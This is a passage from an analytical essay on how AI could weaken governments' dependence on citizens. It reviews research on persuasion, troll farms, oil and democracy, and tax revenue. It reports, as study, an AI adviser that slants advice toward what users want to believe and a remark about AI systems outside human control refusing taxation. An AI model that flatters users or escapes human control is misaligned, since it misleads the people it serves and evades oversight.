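The model assumes that persuasion lasts. If half of this year's shift faded by next year, the elite would stop at about 66% rather than 63%, and its gain would shrink by two-thirds. It's also unclear how far AI has reduced *c*(*x*), the cost of changing opinions rather than of producing messages. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale even with widespread use of AI. The evidence so far is mixed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models outperformed real campaign advertisements, while *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found little effect in a field experiment. Changing opinions may also be of little use to an elite. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues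 (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no correlation between AI's effects on what people think and its effects on what they do, such as signing a petition.

Politics involves many issues, which gives rulers another way to benefit from disagreement. *Controlling Collective Attention* models politicians who choose how to spread a limited amount of information across many policy areas, and citizens who interpret the same data differently. A politician with something to hide releases a little information about everything. Citizens then disagree so much about where the problem lies that they can't act together to investigate it. Kunievsky's elite wants division so that it can change policy, while these politicians want it so that they can avoid scrutiny. They also don't need to persuade anyone, so weak evidence that persuasion works is less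 reassuring about this danger.

Finally, the opposition in Kunievsky's model can't persuade anyone until it takes power. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), which isn't about AI, models a regime and its opponents campaigning at the same time while citizens decide whether to rise up. When the opposition has more to gain relative to the cost of its messages, it sends more of them, and the regime has to be stronger to survive. If AI made persuasion cheaper for everybody, a government could therefore become less secure. That depends on the opposition having the same access to the technology, which a government that controls the leading models could prevent.

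### Voters who know about the manipulation

In Kunievsky's model, changing citizens' minds has a cost, and citizens never consider who is trying to persuade them. By contrast, *Troll Farms*, by the economists Denter and Ginzburg (2024, revised May 2026), models voters who suspect manipulation when deciding whether to re-elect a government. They know that someone is sending them fake messages, and roughly how many, but can't tell a particular fake from genuine news. The paper treats fake messages as almost free to produce and mentions that language models make it particularly easy to flood a platform with them.

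Even suspicious voters can be misled in this model. Take a simplified case with invented numbers. A voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the government is competent, and will vote for it only if she becomes at least 60% sure. Genuine news is right 80% of the time. Without fakes, good news makes her 80% sure, and an incompetent government gets her vote only in the 20% of cases where the news is wrong. Suppose a troll farm then replaces half of the news she sees with favourable fakes. She knows this and discounts good news accordingly, but seeing it still makes her exactly 60% sure, which is enough. An incompetent government now gets her vote 60% of the time, because she sees good news more often.

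More accurate journalism makes this worse. If genuine news were right 90% of the time, an incompetent government would get her vote in only 10% of cases without fakes. But the troll farm could now replace 60% of her news before she stopped believing good news about the government, and the government would then get her vote 64% of the time. Fakes are credible because they look like genuine news, so the troll farm can use more of them when genuine news is more reliable.

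The government's supporters also receive fakes, but theirs are hostile to the government. These voters will stay loyal unless they believe some bad news, and after seeing many invented scandals they disbelieve the real ones too. Denter and Ginzburg point out that researchers have caught real troll farms posting on both sides of an argument, and have usually inferred that the aim was to cause conflict. In this model, a sender does the same thing purely to win votes.

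Denter and Ginzburg conclude, contrary to Kunievsky, that a polarized electorate is harder to manipulate. Suppose the voter above needed to be 75% sure rather than 60%. If the news were right 80% of the time, the troll farm could replace only about 9% of it, and an incompetent government would get her vote about 27% of the time instead of 60%.

The two papers disagree largely because they define polarization differently. Kunievsky means that the public is evenly divided, and his cost of persuasion depends only on how many people the elite moves, so a country split in half by a mild disagreement about a new motorway counts as maximally polarized. Denter and Ginzburg mean that few voters are moderate. A country split evenly between lukewarm voters would be easy to steer in either model, but one split between two immovable camps would be easy to steer only in Kunievsky's. The second kind of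 split is closer to what people usually worry about, and for that kind Denter and Ginzburg's conclusion is more believable.

### Polarization without a manipulator

AI could also divide voters without any ruler intending it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an adviser that has more information than its user and whose objectives include both accuracy and how well off the user will feel. Its advice therefore tilts towards what the user would like to be true. A user who doesn't realise this mistakes flattery for information, and users with different politics end up with different beliefs about the facts.

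Users who understand the tilt can correct for it, but they still learn less than they would from a plain-speaking adviser, because the AI's answers depend less on the truth. The distortion matters most when what a person wants to be true differs from what she expects to be true. It is smaller for people in an echo chamber, who already believe what they want to believe. On this account, a loyal party member who suspects that her party has damaged the economy is at particular risk of not hearing the bad news, though elections depend on voters like her hearing it.

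Commercial motives could have similar effects. In *AI and Social Media*, platforms use AI to recommend whatever keeps people engaged, so users rarely see opinions they dislike, which polarizes voters and, in turn, the parties. Competition between parties makes platforms rely more on targeted advertising, which adds to the polarization, whereas Kunievsky's competing elites sometimes have reason to reduce it. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials in which chatbots made Americans less polarized, so the outcome depends partly on the goals of the people who deploy these systems.

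The models also differ on whether well-informed citizens are safer. Egorov and Sonin find that an AI adviser gives better-informed people more informative and less slanted advice. In Denter and Ginzburg's model, better information helps the manipulator. The results differ because of whether people know the source of a message. Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows what is answering, but someone reading social media may not know whether a person or a machine wrote a post. Denter and Ginzburg note that in earlier models, where voters could tell a manipulator's messages from independent news, better news made manipulation harder. A country that invested in good journalism without a reliable way to identify fakes could therefore make its voters easier to deceive.

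## The historical record: taxes, oil, mass armies and the right to vote

Nobody can yet test these theories on AI, but governments have needed their people's money and service much more at some times than at others. If the argument from dependence is right, we should find that governments treated their citizens better when they needed that money and service more. Most of the evidence concerns oil, which can give a government a large income that very few of its citizens work to produce.

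### Oil and dictatorship

Many big oil exporters are dictatorships. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low, spend freely and pay the army well, so fewer people want to protest and those who do face loyal soldiers. But Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in many ways besides its oil, so simply comparing the two can't show which difference matters.

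Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time. Their data start in 1800, and their main model covers 163 countries and controls for each country's permanent characteristics and for worldwide changes from year to year. If anything, they found that more oil income went with more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals separately. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in eight of these countries and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

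Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and disagreed. For most of those two centuries, oil could hardly have affected politics. No country produced even $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced companies to accept worse terms, and by one estimate the governments' share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

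Andersen and Ross found a resource curse when they allowed the estimated effect of oil to change in about 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in the 53 case studies, which did not compare oil states with other countries. Suppose that over thirty years the average oil state rises from 20 to 30 on a 100-point democracy scale, while the average country without oil rises from 30 to 60. Anyone who looks only at the oil states will see progress and conclude that oil did no harm. The real scores followed this pattern after the mid-1970s, when the oil states became more democratic but the rest of the world improved more.

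The size of the effect is much less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the effect of oil is assumed to have changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is assumed to have changed in 1984. The estimate is fragile because it depends so much on the choice of year. Andersen and Ross think the model understates the harm because it includes democracies, where other studies find that oil has no average effect. They also admit they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause. Many dictatorships in Latin America and Eastern Europe fell in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons that had little to do with oil. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, also note that some researchers find a resource curse only in the Middle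 East.

If nationalisation does explain the change, a large oil industry is politically dangerous only when its money reaches the government. The same would apply to AI. If all of a country's AI profits went to foreign firms, the country might be poorer, but its government would still have to raise revenue from its own people.

Later studies mostly support Andersen and Ross. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier research and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied with a country's region and institutions, but combining studies can't remove a bias they all share. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, addressed one such bias by using geology, since petroleum forms only in sedimentary basins and governments don't choose where those are. Cassidy found that oil production impedes democracy and weakens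 a state's capacity to tax, though it also makes the country richer. This is better evidence of a causal effect, provided the basins affect politics only through oil.

However, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tested the post-1980 result with additional measures of democracy and found that it was not robust. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found a resource curse when they didn't account for the countries' earlier institutions, so some of the apparent effect of oil may be due to poor earlier institutions.

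Oil money probably helps existing dictators stay in power. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships, which is what people in rich countries fear from AI.

### When the oil runs down

If oil money makes a government less accountable, losing that money should make it more accountable. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested this on 36 countries whose oil and gas production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. The exact year of a peak is hard to predict because it depends on the geology and management of many separate fields, so politicians are unlikely to have acted on it in advance.

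Before the peak, democracy in these countries followed the general trend among oil producers. Fifteen years after it, their democracy scores were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP in the first ten years after the peak. Pro-democracy protests became more common, and governments didn't respond with more repression.

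This is the most direct historical evidence for implicit alignment, because it follows the same governments as they lose an income that did not come from their citizens' work. But Andersen and colleagues don't fully rule out that the collapse of communism explains part of the result. They checked that their finding doesn't depend on any single country, and that it holds without thirteen countries where a war, coup or other upheaval happened around the time of the peak. The thirteen don't include Albania, Hungary or Romania, which became more democratic when communism collapsed. If each gained 50 points for that reason, together they could account for about 4 of the 9 points in the average.

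It's also unclear why losing oil money had this effect. A government with less oil money may have to tax its people and listen to them in return, as the argument from dependence suggests. Or it may be too poor to pay its soldiers and buy off its critics. The study can't separate these explanations, but either would be a reason to worry about AI, which could make governments both richer and less dependent on taxpayers. Even so, a country that gains democracy when its oil runs down wouldn't necessarily lose it if the oil came back, because it is harder to abolish existing rights than to refuse new ones.

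### Norway and the towns of Brazil

Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, more than fifty years after all its adult citizens gained the vote, and it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. Bhavnani and colleagues discuss the political scientist Terry Karl's explanation, which gives much of the credit to institutions Norway already had. These institutions settled disputes through routine procedures, corrected bad policies and limited the scramble for public money. Norway was also already rich enough that its government felt no strong need for a new source of revenue.

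Norway matters for the AI analogy because the democracies of North America and western Europe look much more like Norway in 1969 than like Saudi Arabia before its oil. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can survive a huge windfall. But Norwegians carried on working and paying high taxes, so their government still needed them. Their experience therefore doesn't show whether a democracy could survive if its government no longer needed its people.

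Even in countries with worse institutions, resource money usually replaces only a small part of ordinary taxation. Clase (2026) reports in *The "Resource Curse"* that each additional 1% of GDP in resource income is associated with a fall in tax revenue of 0.2% of GDP. At that rate, a country with resource income worth 20% of GDP would collect only about 4% of GDP less in tax than one with none. A collapse in paid work could reduce a state's dependence on its taxpayers much more than resource income does.

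Early advantages may not protect a country from the resource curse forever. Molla, Levin and Weber (2026), in *Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps*, modelled places that rely on extractive industries and found that those with more skills and stronger social ties initially were more likely to develop diverse economies. But a shock such as a fall in commodity prices could abruptly push a diverse economy into the curse, and reversing the shock might not restore it. The mathematical model shows how such a trap could work, but it can't show how close Norway or any other country is to one.

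Norway is also only one country. Bhavnani and colleagues looked for the same protection in 939 Brazilian municipalities, over four elections between 2000 and 2012. A legal formula gives coastal towns a share of offshore oil royalties based on geography, population and the oil price. Mayors can't influence any of these, and the wells are too far out to affect most local economies, so the money is distributed almost at random.

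A large increase in royalties (one standard deviation) raised the incumbent mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points, or 22%, in towns with weak local institutions, but had no detectable effect in towns with strong ones. Where institutions were weak, mayors used the money to hire more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. These methods suggest that the mayors were buying support, though re-election is not in itself a sign of bad government.

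The way Bhavnani and colleagues measured institutions limits what we can conclude about AI. Their main measure of a strong town is the local tax it collects as a share of its economy. A town that collects a lot of tax may have competent auditors, but it also depends more on its taxpayers, so the result could reflect explicit alignment, implicit alignment or both. They got similar results when they counted the local councils that oversee services such as schools, which is a better measure of formal control, but they warn that the oil money may itself have affected the councils. The evidence from Brazil therefore supports the lesson people draw from Norway, but it doesn't show that institutions can work when the government doesn't need taxpayers.

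### Do taxpayers demand more?

Two field experiments have directly tested whether paying tax changes what individuals do, which comparisons between countries or towns can't show. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, began sending collectors from door to door to ask for property tax. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* uses this campaign as an experiment, because the government chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods to visit. The collectors registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the wall of the house and asked for the money on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, people were supposed to pay at the ministry, and almost nobody did.

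The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made residents about 5 percentage points, or 31%, more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an assessment of the government. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

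People who paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who refused. Weigel thinks the most likely explanation is bargaining, because many speakers at the meetings wanted better services before they would pay. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" The argument from dependence predicts this behaviour, since citizens can bargain only if they have something the government wants. But Weigel measured what people demanded, and more demands don't prove that the government became more responsive.

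*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012) compared taxes with windfalls more directly. Paler's team visited 1,863 randomly chosen people in Blora, an Indonesian district that receives oil money and large transfers from the central government. Some received 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and heard that most of the district's budget came from such windfalls. Others received 14,000 rupiah and handed back 4,000 as a pretend tax, so everyone ended up with the same amount. This second group heard about the part of the budget that came from taxes.

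The pretend tax raised the share of people who wanted to monitor the budget by 5 percentage points, and the share who used a postcard to tell the district government to do a better job by 6 points. It had no clear effect on political participation in general, including whether people returned a postcard at all. Loomas and colleagues reran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's page on *Keeping the Public Purse*.

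These effects are small, and the experiment was artificial. People may feel differently about paying tax on their wages than about returning money that a visitor has just given them. Nearly all of the households also already paid some tax, so Paler couldn't compare taxpayers with people who had never paid tax.

Paler also told some participants how the district spent its money, including how little went on services for citizens. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) reports that once the windfall group had this information, it cared as much about misuse as the tax group did. Citizens who stop paying income tax might therefore take less interest in the budget but still object to waste when a newspaper or an auditor reports it. That would make public accounts and a free press more valuable in a country funded by AI profits.

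Both experiments are also imperfect guides to the future. Weigel studied people the state was asking to pay tax for the first time, whereas AI would remove the tax payments of people who have voted and complained to their representatives for decades. Those habits could last a long time, or weaken as a new generation grew up without ever paying tax on wages.

### Mass armies

Military service gave citizens another source of bargaining power. Tilly describes an exchange of soldiers for rights, which depends on governments wanting very large armies. For most of history, they couldn't have used them. In a 2014 article on technology and the mass army, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies practical in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying far more men, and that precise long-range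 weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. They found little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in the level of mobilisation.

The age of the mass army overlaps with the period when most Western countries gave all men the vote. This fits the theory, but cities, trade unions and political parties grew in the same period, and the study explains the size of armies rather than the right to vote. Not every government that needed soldiers gave them political power. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1814, but until 1918 it weighted men's votes by the tax they paid. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906.

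The period after armies stopped needing so many men is the more useful test for AI. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither took the vote away from men it no longer conscripted. Britain lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, when it had no draft. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument from dependence, in which people lose their rights soon after the need that produced those rights ends. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because both governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

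### The threat of revolt in 1832

Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which an elite gives the poor the vote out of fear, is easier to test on a single reform than across centuries. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested it on Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 in a 2015 article. In 1830 and 1831, English farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing their winter work. Aidt and Franck counted these "Swing riots" within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the results of the 1831 election, in which parliamentary reform was the main issue.

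Places with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform. Existing voters, who were mostly well off, seem to have decided that reform was safer than refusing it. But the locations of the riots weren't random, so it's hard to rule out that places with angry labourers also had voters who were already turning towards reform.

Aidt and Franck later studied how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831, and found a larger role for peaceful campaigning. Violence in towns had some influence on members, but violence in the countryside did not. Some members also supported the bill because they expected to gain politically. So fear was probably one of several reasons for the reform, as Acemoglu and Robinson themselves accept for the wider history of voting rights.

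A threat can produce concessions to people other than those making it. The 1832 Act mainly benefited middle-class men with property, and most farm labourers, the group the rioters came from, couldn't vote until after 1884.

The riots are still unusually relevant to AI because machines were replacing the rioters' labor. The rioters were dangerous enough to frighten voters even though their labor was losing value.

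### Votes for people the state didn't need

Many people have gained the vote without a war, a revolt or a new need for their money. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a long campaign of petitions and meetings. Swiss men voted in 1971 to let women take part in federal elections, though the army didn't conscript women and nobody expected them to revolt. Swiss women had already worked and paid taxes for generations, so the country's need for their work and taxes had not been enough to win them the vote.

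Prisoners are an even clearer case, because they pay little tax, can't fight or leave, and would do the economy very little harm by striking. Yet in 2002 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that all prisoners could vote in federal elections. It based the decision on the constitution, a form of explicit alignment that theories of dependence tend to underrate.

Elites can also have selfish reasons to share power when nobody threatens them. *Building State and Citizen*, an earlier version of Weigel's paper, mentions Lizzeri and Persico's theory that elites may extend the vote to justify higher taxes for public projects they want themselves. If so, the usual story of taxpayers demanding representation reverses the order of events, and a historical link between taxes and votes is weak evidence of which caused the other.

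These cases are strong evidence that governments sometimes grant rights to people they don't need. But like pensioners, the new voters lived among people whose work and taxes the state needed, and they gained their rights through parliaments, referendums and courts that were already strong.

### How far oil resembles AI

Oil may be too mild a comparison, because oil revenue replaces citizens' taxes but not their work as officials, soldiers and teachers, while advanced AI could replace both. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are closer to this situation than most oil states. Foreigners make up the great majority of their residents and do most of the work, including much of the teaching and nursing. Citizens live well on oil and gas revenue but have little say in who governs them. Foreign workers have even less say, although the economy would stop without them, because the government can deport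 those who make demands. Being economically necessary therefore doesn't guarantee political power. The two countries also suggest that a state can stop depending on its citizens' labour and still treat them generously, at least while there is plenty of money and the ruling families want their support.

The comparison with oil may overstate the danger, because few of the states that grew rich on oil already had the courts and parties of an established democracy. AI profits would also go to private companies first, and a parliament would have to decide how much the state could take. No established democracy has had a government that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their work, so we can't tell from the historical record whether these protections would be enough.

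## Fiscal calculations: what happens to tax revenue when AI replaces labour

Oil money shows what can happen when a government has a large income that few of its citizens worked for. Most rich democracies today get much of their revenue from their citizens' work. Tax statistics show roughly how much they rely on wages, and simple arithmetic then gives the change in revenue if AI did more of the work and tax rates stayed the same.

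### Where tax revenue comes from

Taxes in the 38 OECD countries, most of them rich, averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest on record. The latest full breakdown, in the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), is for 2023.

| Source | Average share of tax revenue, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% |
| Value added tax (VAT) | 20.5% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% |
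| Other taxes on goods and services | 10.8% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% |
| Everything else | 2.6% |

Social security contributions come mostly out of pay, but people also pay income tax on pensions, rents and dividends. The OECD (2025) separated these sources of income for 29 countries and found that tax on employees' earnings came to 6.0% of GDP, out of 8.6% for all personal income tax. If the same proportion holds for the other members, about 42% of all tax revenue comes directly from wages. This is a rough estimate, and it understates how much revenue depends on wages, because people also pay much of their VAT out of wages.

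Countries differ widely around this average. Germany gets 65% of its tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions, while Chile gets only 15%. In low- and middle-income countries, taxes on goods and services average more than half of the total, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. At the other extreme, *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts labour's share of US federal revenue at about three quarters, though this figure appears to include tax on retirement income.

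### Revenue and dependence: a worked example

People often confuse how much money a government has with whom it depends on for it. Suppose national income is 100, and the government takes 35% of wages and 15% of income from capital, such as profits and rents. The 15% is an assumption, but the 35% is realistic, since taxes and contributions for a single worker on the average wage came to 35.1% of employment costs across the OECD in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

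| Labour share and other changes | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Share from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21 | 6 | 27 | 78% |
| 30% | 10.5 | 10.5 | 21 | 50% |
| 30%, national income doubles | 21 | 21 | 42 | 50% |
| 30%, tax on capital rises to 23.6% | 10.5 | 16.5 | 27 | 39% |

If AI halves the labour share, revenue falls from 27 to 21. Growth can make up the shortfall once national income has risen by 29%, which takes about 13 years at 2% a year. If income doubles, revenue reaches 42. But wages still provide only half of revenue, however much the economy grows.

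As with the ruler whose revenue grew to 1,000, the smaller share makes the government seem less dependent on its workers than it is. When income doubles, the government still collects 21 from wages, as it did at the start, but without that money it would have 21 left to spend rather than 6.

Raising the tax on capital restores revenue without any growth, but wages then provide only 39% of it. A finance minister would count that as a success, but the smaller share from wages would add to the worries of anyone who thinks governments look after people because they need people's taxes.

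The example leaves out consumption taxes, so wages start at 78% of revenue rather than 42%. This makes it more like the US federal government, which has no VAT, than like most of Europe.

### Taxing the use of AI

*Position*, the paper on token taxes, proposes adding a percentage tax to the price of tokens. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The money would go to the customer's country, so countries without large AI companies, such as Greece or Argentina, could also collect it.

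AI companies would have good reason to under-report their token counts. Only they can see everything a model generates, including "reasoning" tokens that never reach the customer, and the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. *Position* proposes that the cloud companies running the models check the counts. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do the checks or set the standard rates reliably. A firm that ran an open model on its own computers would avoid the cloud companies' checks, and catching it might require an international register of advanced chips.

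*Position* also addresses the objection that the tax would slow AI adoption and drive companies abroad. It proposes exempting small firms and starting to collect the tax only once AI is producing transformative growth. Foreign pressure may be harder to handle. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, most of which American companies provide. The paper suggests that a bloc such as the European Union could resist such pressure better than a single country.

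A bigger weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. Economists generally favour this, because taxes on what businesses buy build up along the supply chain and discourage investment. But a firm that replaces its accountants with AI is a business customer, so the tokens it buys would be exempt, even though this kind of replacement is what erodes the government's revenue. Consumers would have to spend 60% of national income on AI for a 10% tax to recover the 6 lost in the example.

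In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect revenue from a token tax to fade anyway. In their model, production needs machines and either people or AI to direct them. If AI can direct all the machines, software becomes plentiful, while computers and robots remain scarce. Nearly all income then goes to hardware owners, and AI software's share shrinks towards zero. This assumes that each input earns roughly in proportion to what it contributes. A few AI companies with enough market power to keep their prices high could remain worth taxing for much longer.

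### Taxing consumption and capital

Governments can't make up for falling wages simply by taxing them more. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise. *Position* gives their result, as a share of national income, as

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people cut back on paid work when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 46% of national income when the labour share is 60%, and 26% when it is 30%. Reaching 26% would require a tax rate of 87%. At a labour share of 5%, the limit is below 5%.

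Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend moving towards taxes on consumption during the period when people do less of the work but still do most of the consuming. In their model, a permanent 25% tax on spending is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. People who live off their wealth pay the tax when they spend it. An ordinary sales tax falls hardest on poorer people because they spend a larger share of their income, but a government could instead tax each person's income minus savings, at rates that rise with the amount spent.

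A consumption tax preserves less of the government's dependence on citizens than it seems to. Suppose a woman lives entirely on a state payment of $1,000 a month and spends it all. With a 25% tax on what she buys, $200 goes back to the government. The government counts this as tax revenue, but it would be no poorer if it paid her $800 and taxed her nothing.

Korinek and Lockwood are much less keen on taxing capital at this stage. They would tax monopoly profits and other returns above what it takes to attract investment, but they compare taxing computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek sits unpaid on an advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company, though he and Lockwood state that it had no input.) Growiec and colleagues are more favourable to taxing capital, because a fully automated economy has little other income to redistribute. The disagreement is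 partly about aims, since Korinek and Lockwood give more weight to growth and Growiec and colleagues study inequality.

If AI systems eventually run companies themselves and reinvest almost everything, Korinek and Lockwood would tax their capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems outside human control would let anyone tax them. But while people remain in charge, he thinks taxing capital is less radical than the theory implies. Most countries already do it, and he argues that it helps people accept the economic system as legitimate.

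Profits from AI may also be too small at first to compensate the workers who lose out. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an AI monopoly whose profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it competes with. A government that wanted to compensate those workers would also have to tax people whose wages AI raises, such as the engineers who build it. Later, taxing the profits alone would be enough. Until then, the government would still depend partly on taxing wages, and would rely heavily on a small, well-paid group.

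Capital can leave a country more easily than workers can, and Growiec and colleagues expect a country that taxed it heavily while acting alone to lose some to tax havens. Governments are reluctant to deter investors. Nordqvist's *OECD finds tax reforms favor investment while budget pressures grow* (2026) reports that in 2025 they did relatively little to raise taxes and offered incentives for investment, despite pressure on their budgets. But competition for investment hasn't stopped them from taxing profits. Across 135 jurisdictions, corporate tax rose from an average of 12.3% of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). Land can't leave, which makes it attractive to tax, but Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that all natural resources together earn less than 5% of income.

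### Public funds and private shares

Governments could also own part of the AI industry through a public wealth fund, which would buy shares in AI companies and spend the returns on services or payments to citizens. Korinek and Lockwood like this as a form of insurance. If AI achieves less than expected, the fund earns little, but people keep their jobs and go on paying tax. If AI takes over their work, the fund grows as revenue from wage taxes falls.

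The fund would make the government richer without making it more dependent on its citizens. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies' dividends would be very close to a rentier state, even if its parliament controlled the fund.

Universal basic capital would give the shares to individuals instead. Growiec and colleagues conclude that this is one of the most promising ways to reduce inequality in an automated economy, along with a basic income paid for by taxing capital. The tax would leave ownership in a few hands, and the owners would have an incentive to hide their wealth or to lobby for a basic income that grew more slowly than their profits. Universal shares avoid that problem, but only if people can't sell them, because the rich would otherwise soon buy them up.

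Like the compulsory investments that Davidson proposed, such shares would free people from relying on a yearly decision to pay them. But owning shares would not give citizens back the power to withhold something the government needs, because dividends arrive whether or not the shareholder cooperates. This would be true even though the government could tax the dividends and so draw revenue from its citizens' income again.

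### Could a government discipline people who live on transfers?

Kulveit and colleagues fear that payments would give the state leverage over citizens. This risk is most realistic where officials choose who gets paid. In *Conditionality and Coercion*, a 2019 book on elections in rural Hungary and Romania, Isabela Mares and Lauren Young describe local politicians pressuring poor voters by threatening their access to benefits and public-works jobs. State pensions are much harder to use this way because the law fixes who qualifies.

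A basic income with no conditions would also leave officials little discretion. Weinzierl doubts that a large one would help people cope with losing their careers, and suggests subsidising work instead, including meaningful activities that nobody pays for today. He may be right about what people need, but somebody would have to decide which activities qualified, and a government could subsidise people who run food banks but exclude those who run opposition newspapers.

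The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* is more hopeful about redistribution in rich democracies. Governments now limit benefits partly because they can't afford more and partly because they worry people will stop working. If machines did the work and produced far more, both reasons would weaken, and politicians who wanted to win elections would share the proceeds.

How easily the government could compensate people who lose out depends on growth. In the worked example without growth, workers' pay after tax falls from 39 to 19.5, and making up the difference would take almost all of the government's remaining revenue of 21. If income doubles, total pay is the same as at the start, and the government has an extra 15 to spend on the people who lost out.

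The hopeful view also relies entirely on explicit alignment, since politicians would share the money to win votes. For that reason, the same article is pessimistic about poor countries, whose people can't vote in American elections and would no longer have cheap labour to sell. Rich countries have rarely made large, lasting transfers to foreigners, and The Argument sees little reason to expect them to start.

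### What the figures show so far

Figures published in 2026 show no sign that AI is reducing revenue from taxes on wages. The tax on an average single worker in the OECD rose from 34.9% of employment costs in 2024 to 35.1% in 2025, its highest level since 2016. Wages rose faster than prices in 35 of the 38 countries in 2025, according to London Loves Business' *Taxes on labour continue to rise across OECD countries* (2026). In 2024, the latest year with comparable revenue data, social contributions grew as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries, and personal income tax did in 28.

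Average wages can rise while firms hire fewer people, so these figures don't rule out an effect on jobs. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment among young US workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, while employment among experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. *Position* cites this as a 16% rise in unemployment, which is a different measure. Young workers earn less and pay less tax than their older colleagues, so many entry-level jobs could disappear before governments noticed much change in revenue.

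Tax data show a slow shift from labour to capital, but it began before the current wave of AI. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of personal income tax from employees' earnings fell in 19 of the 29 OECD countries with figures, and the share from capital rose in 17 of those 19. Tax on earnings still grew as a share of GDP in most of the 29. The OECD released provisional 2024 figures at the end of 2025, so on the same schedule its first figures for 2026 will appear in late 2027.

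## Controlled experiments: AI that tries to persuade voters

Losing wage taxes would weaken implicit alignment. Explicit alignment is also vulnerable, because elections depend on what voters believe, and many voters now get information from chatbots. If chatbots could reliably change votes, the people who write their instructions would be able to influence elections. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on well over 100,000 people. A chatbot can change a fair number of minds in ten minutes when people have agreed to discuss politics with it, but it has very little effect when it works politics into ordinary conversation.

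### Chatbots and candidates in three countries

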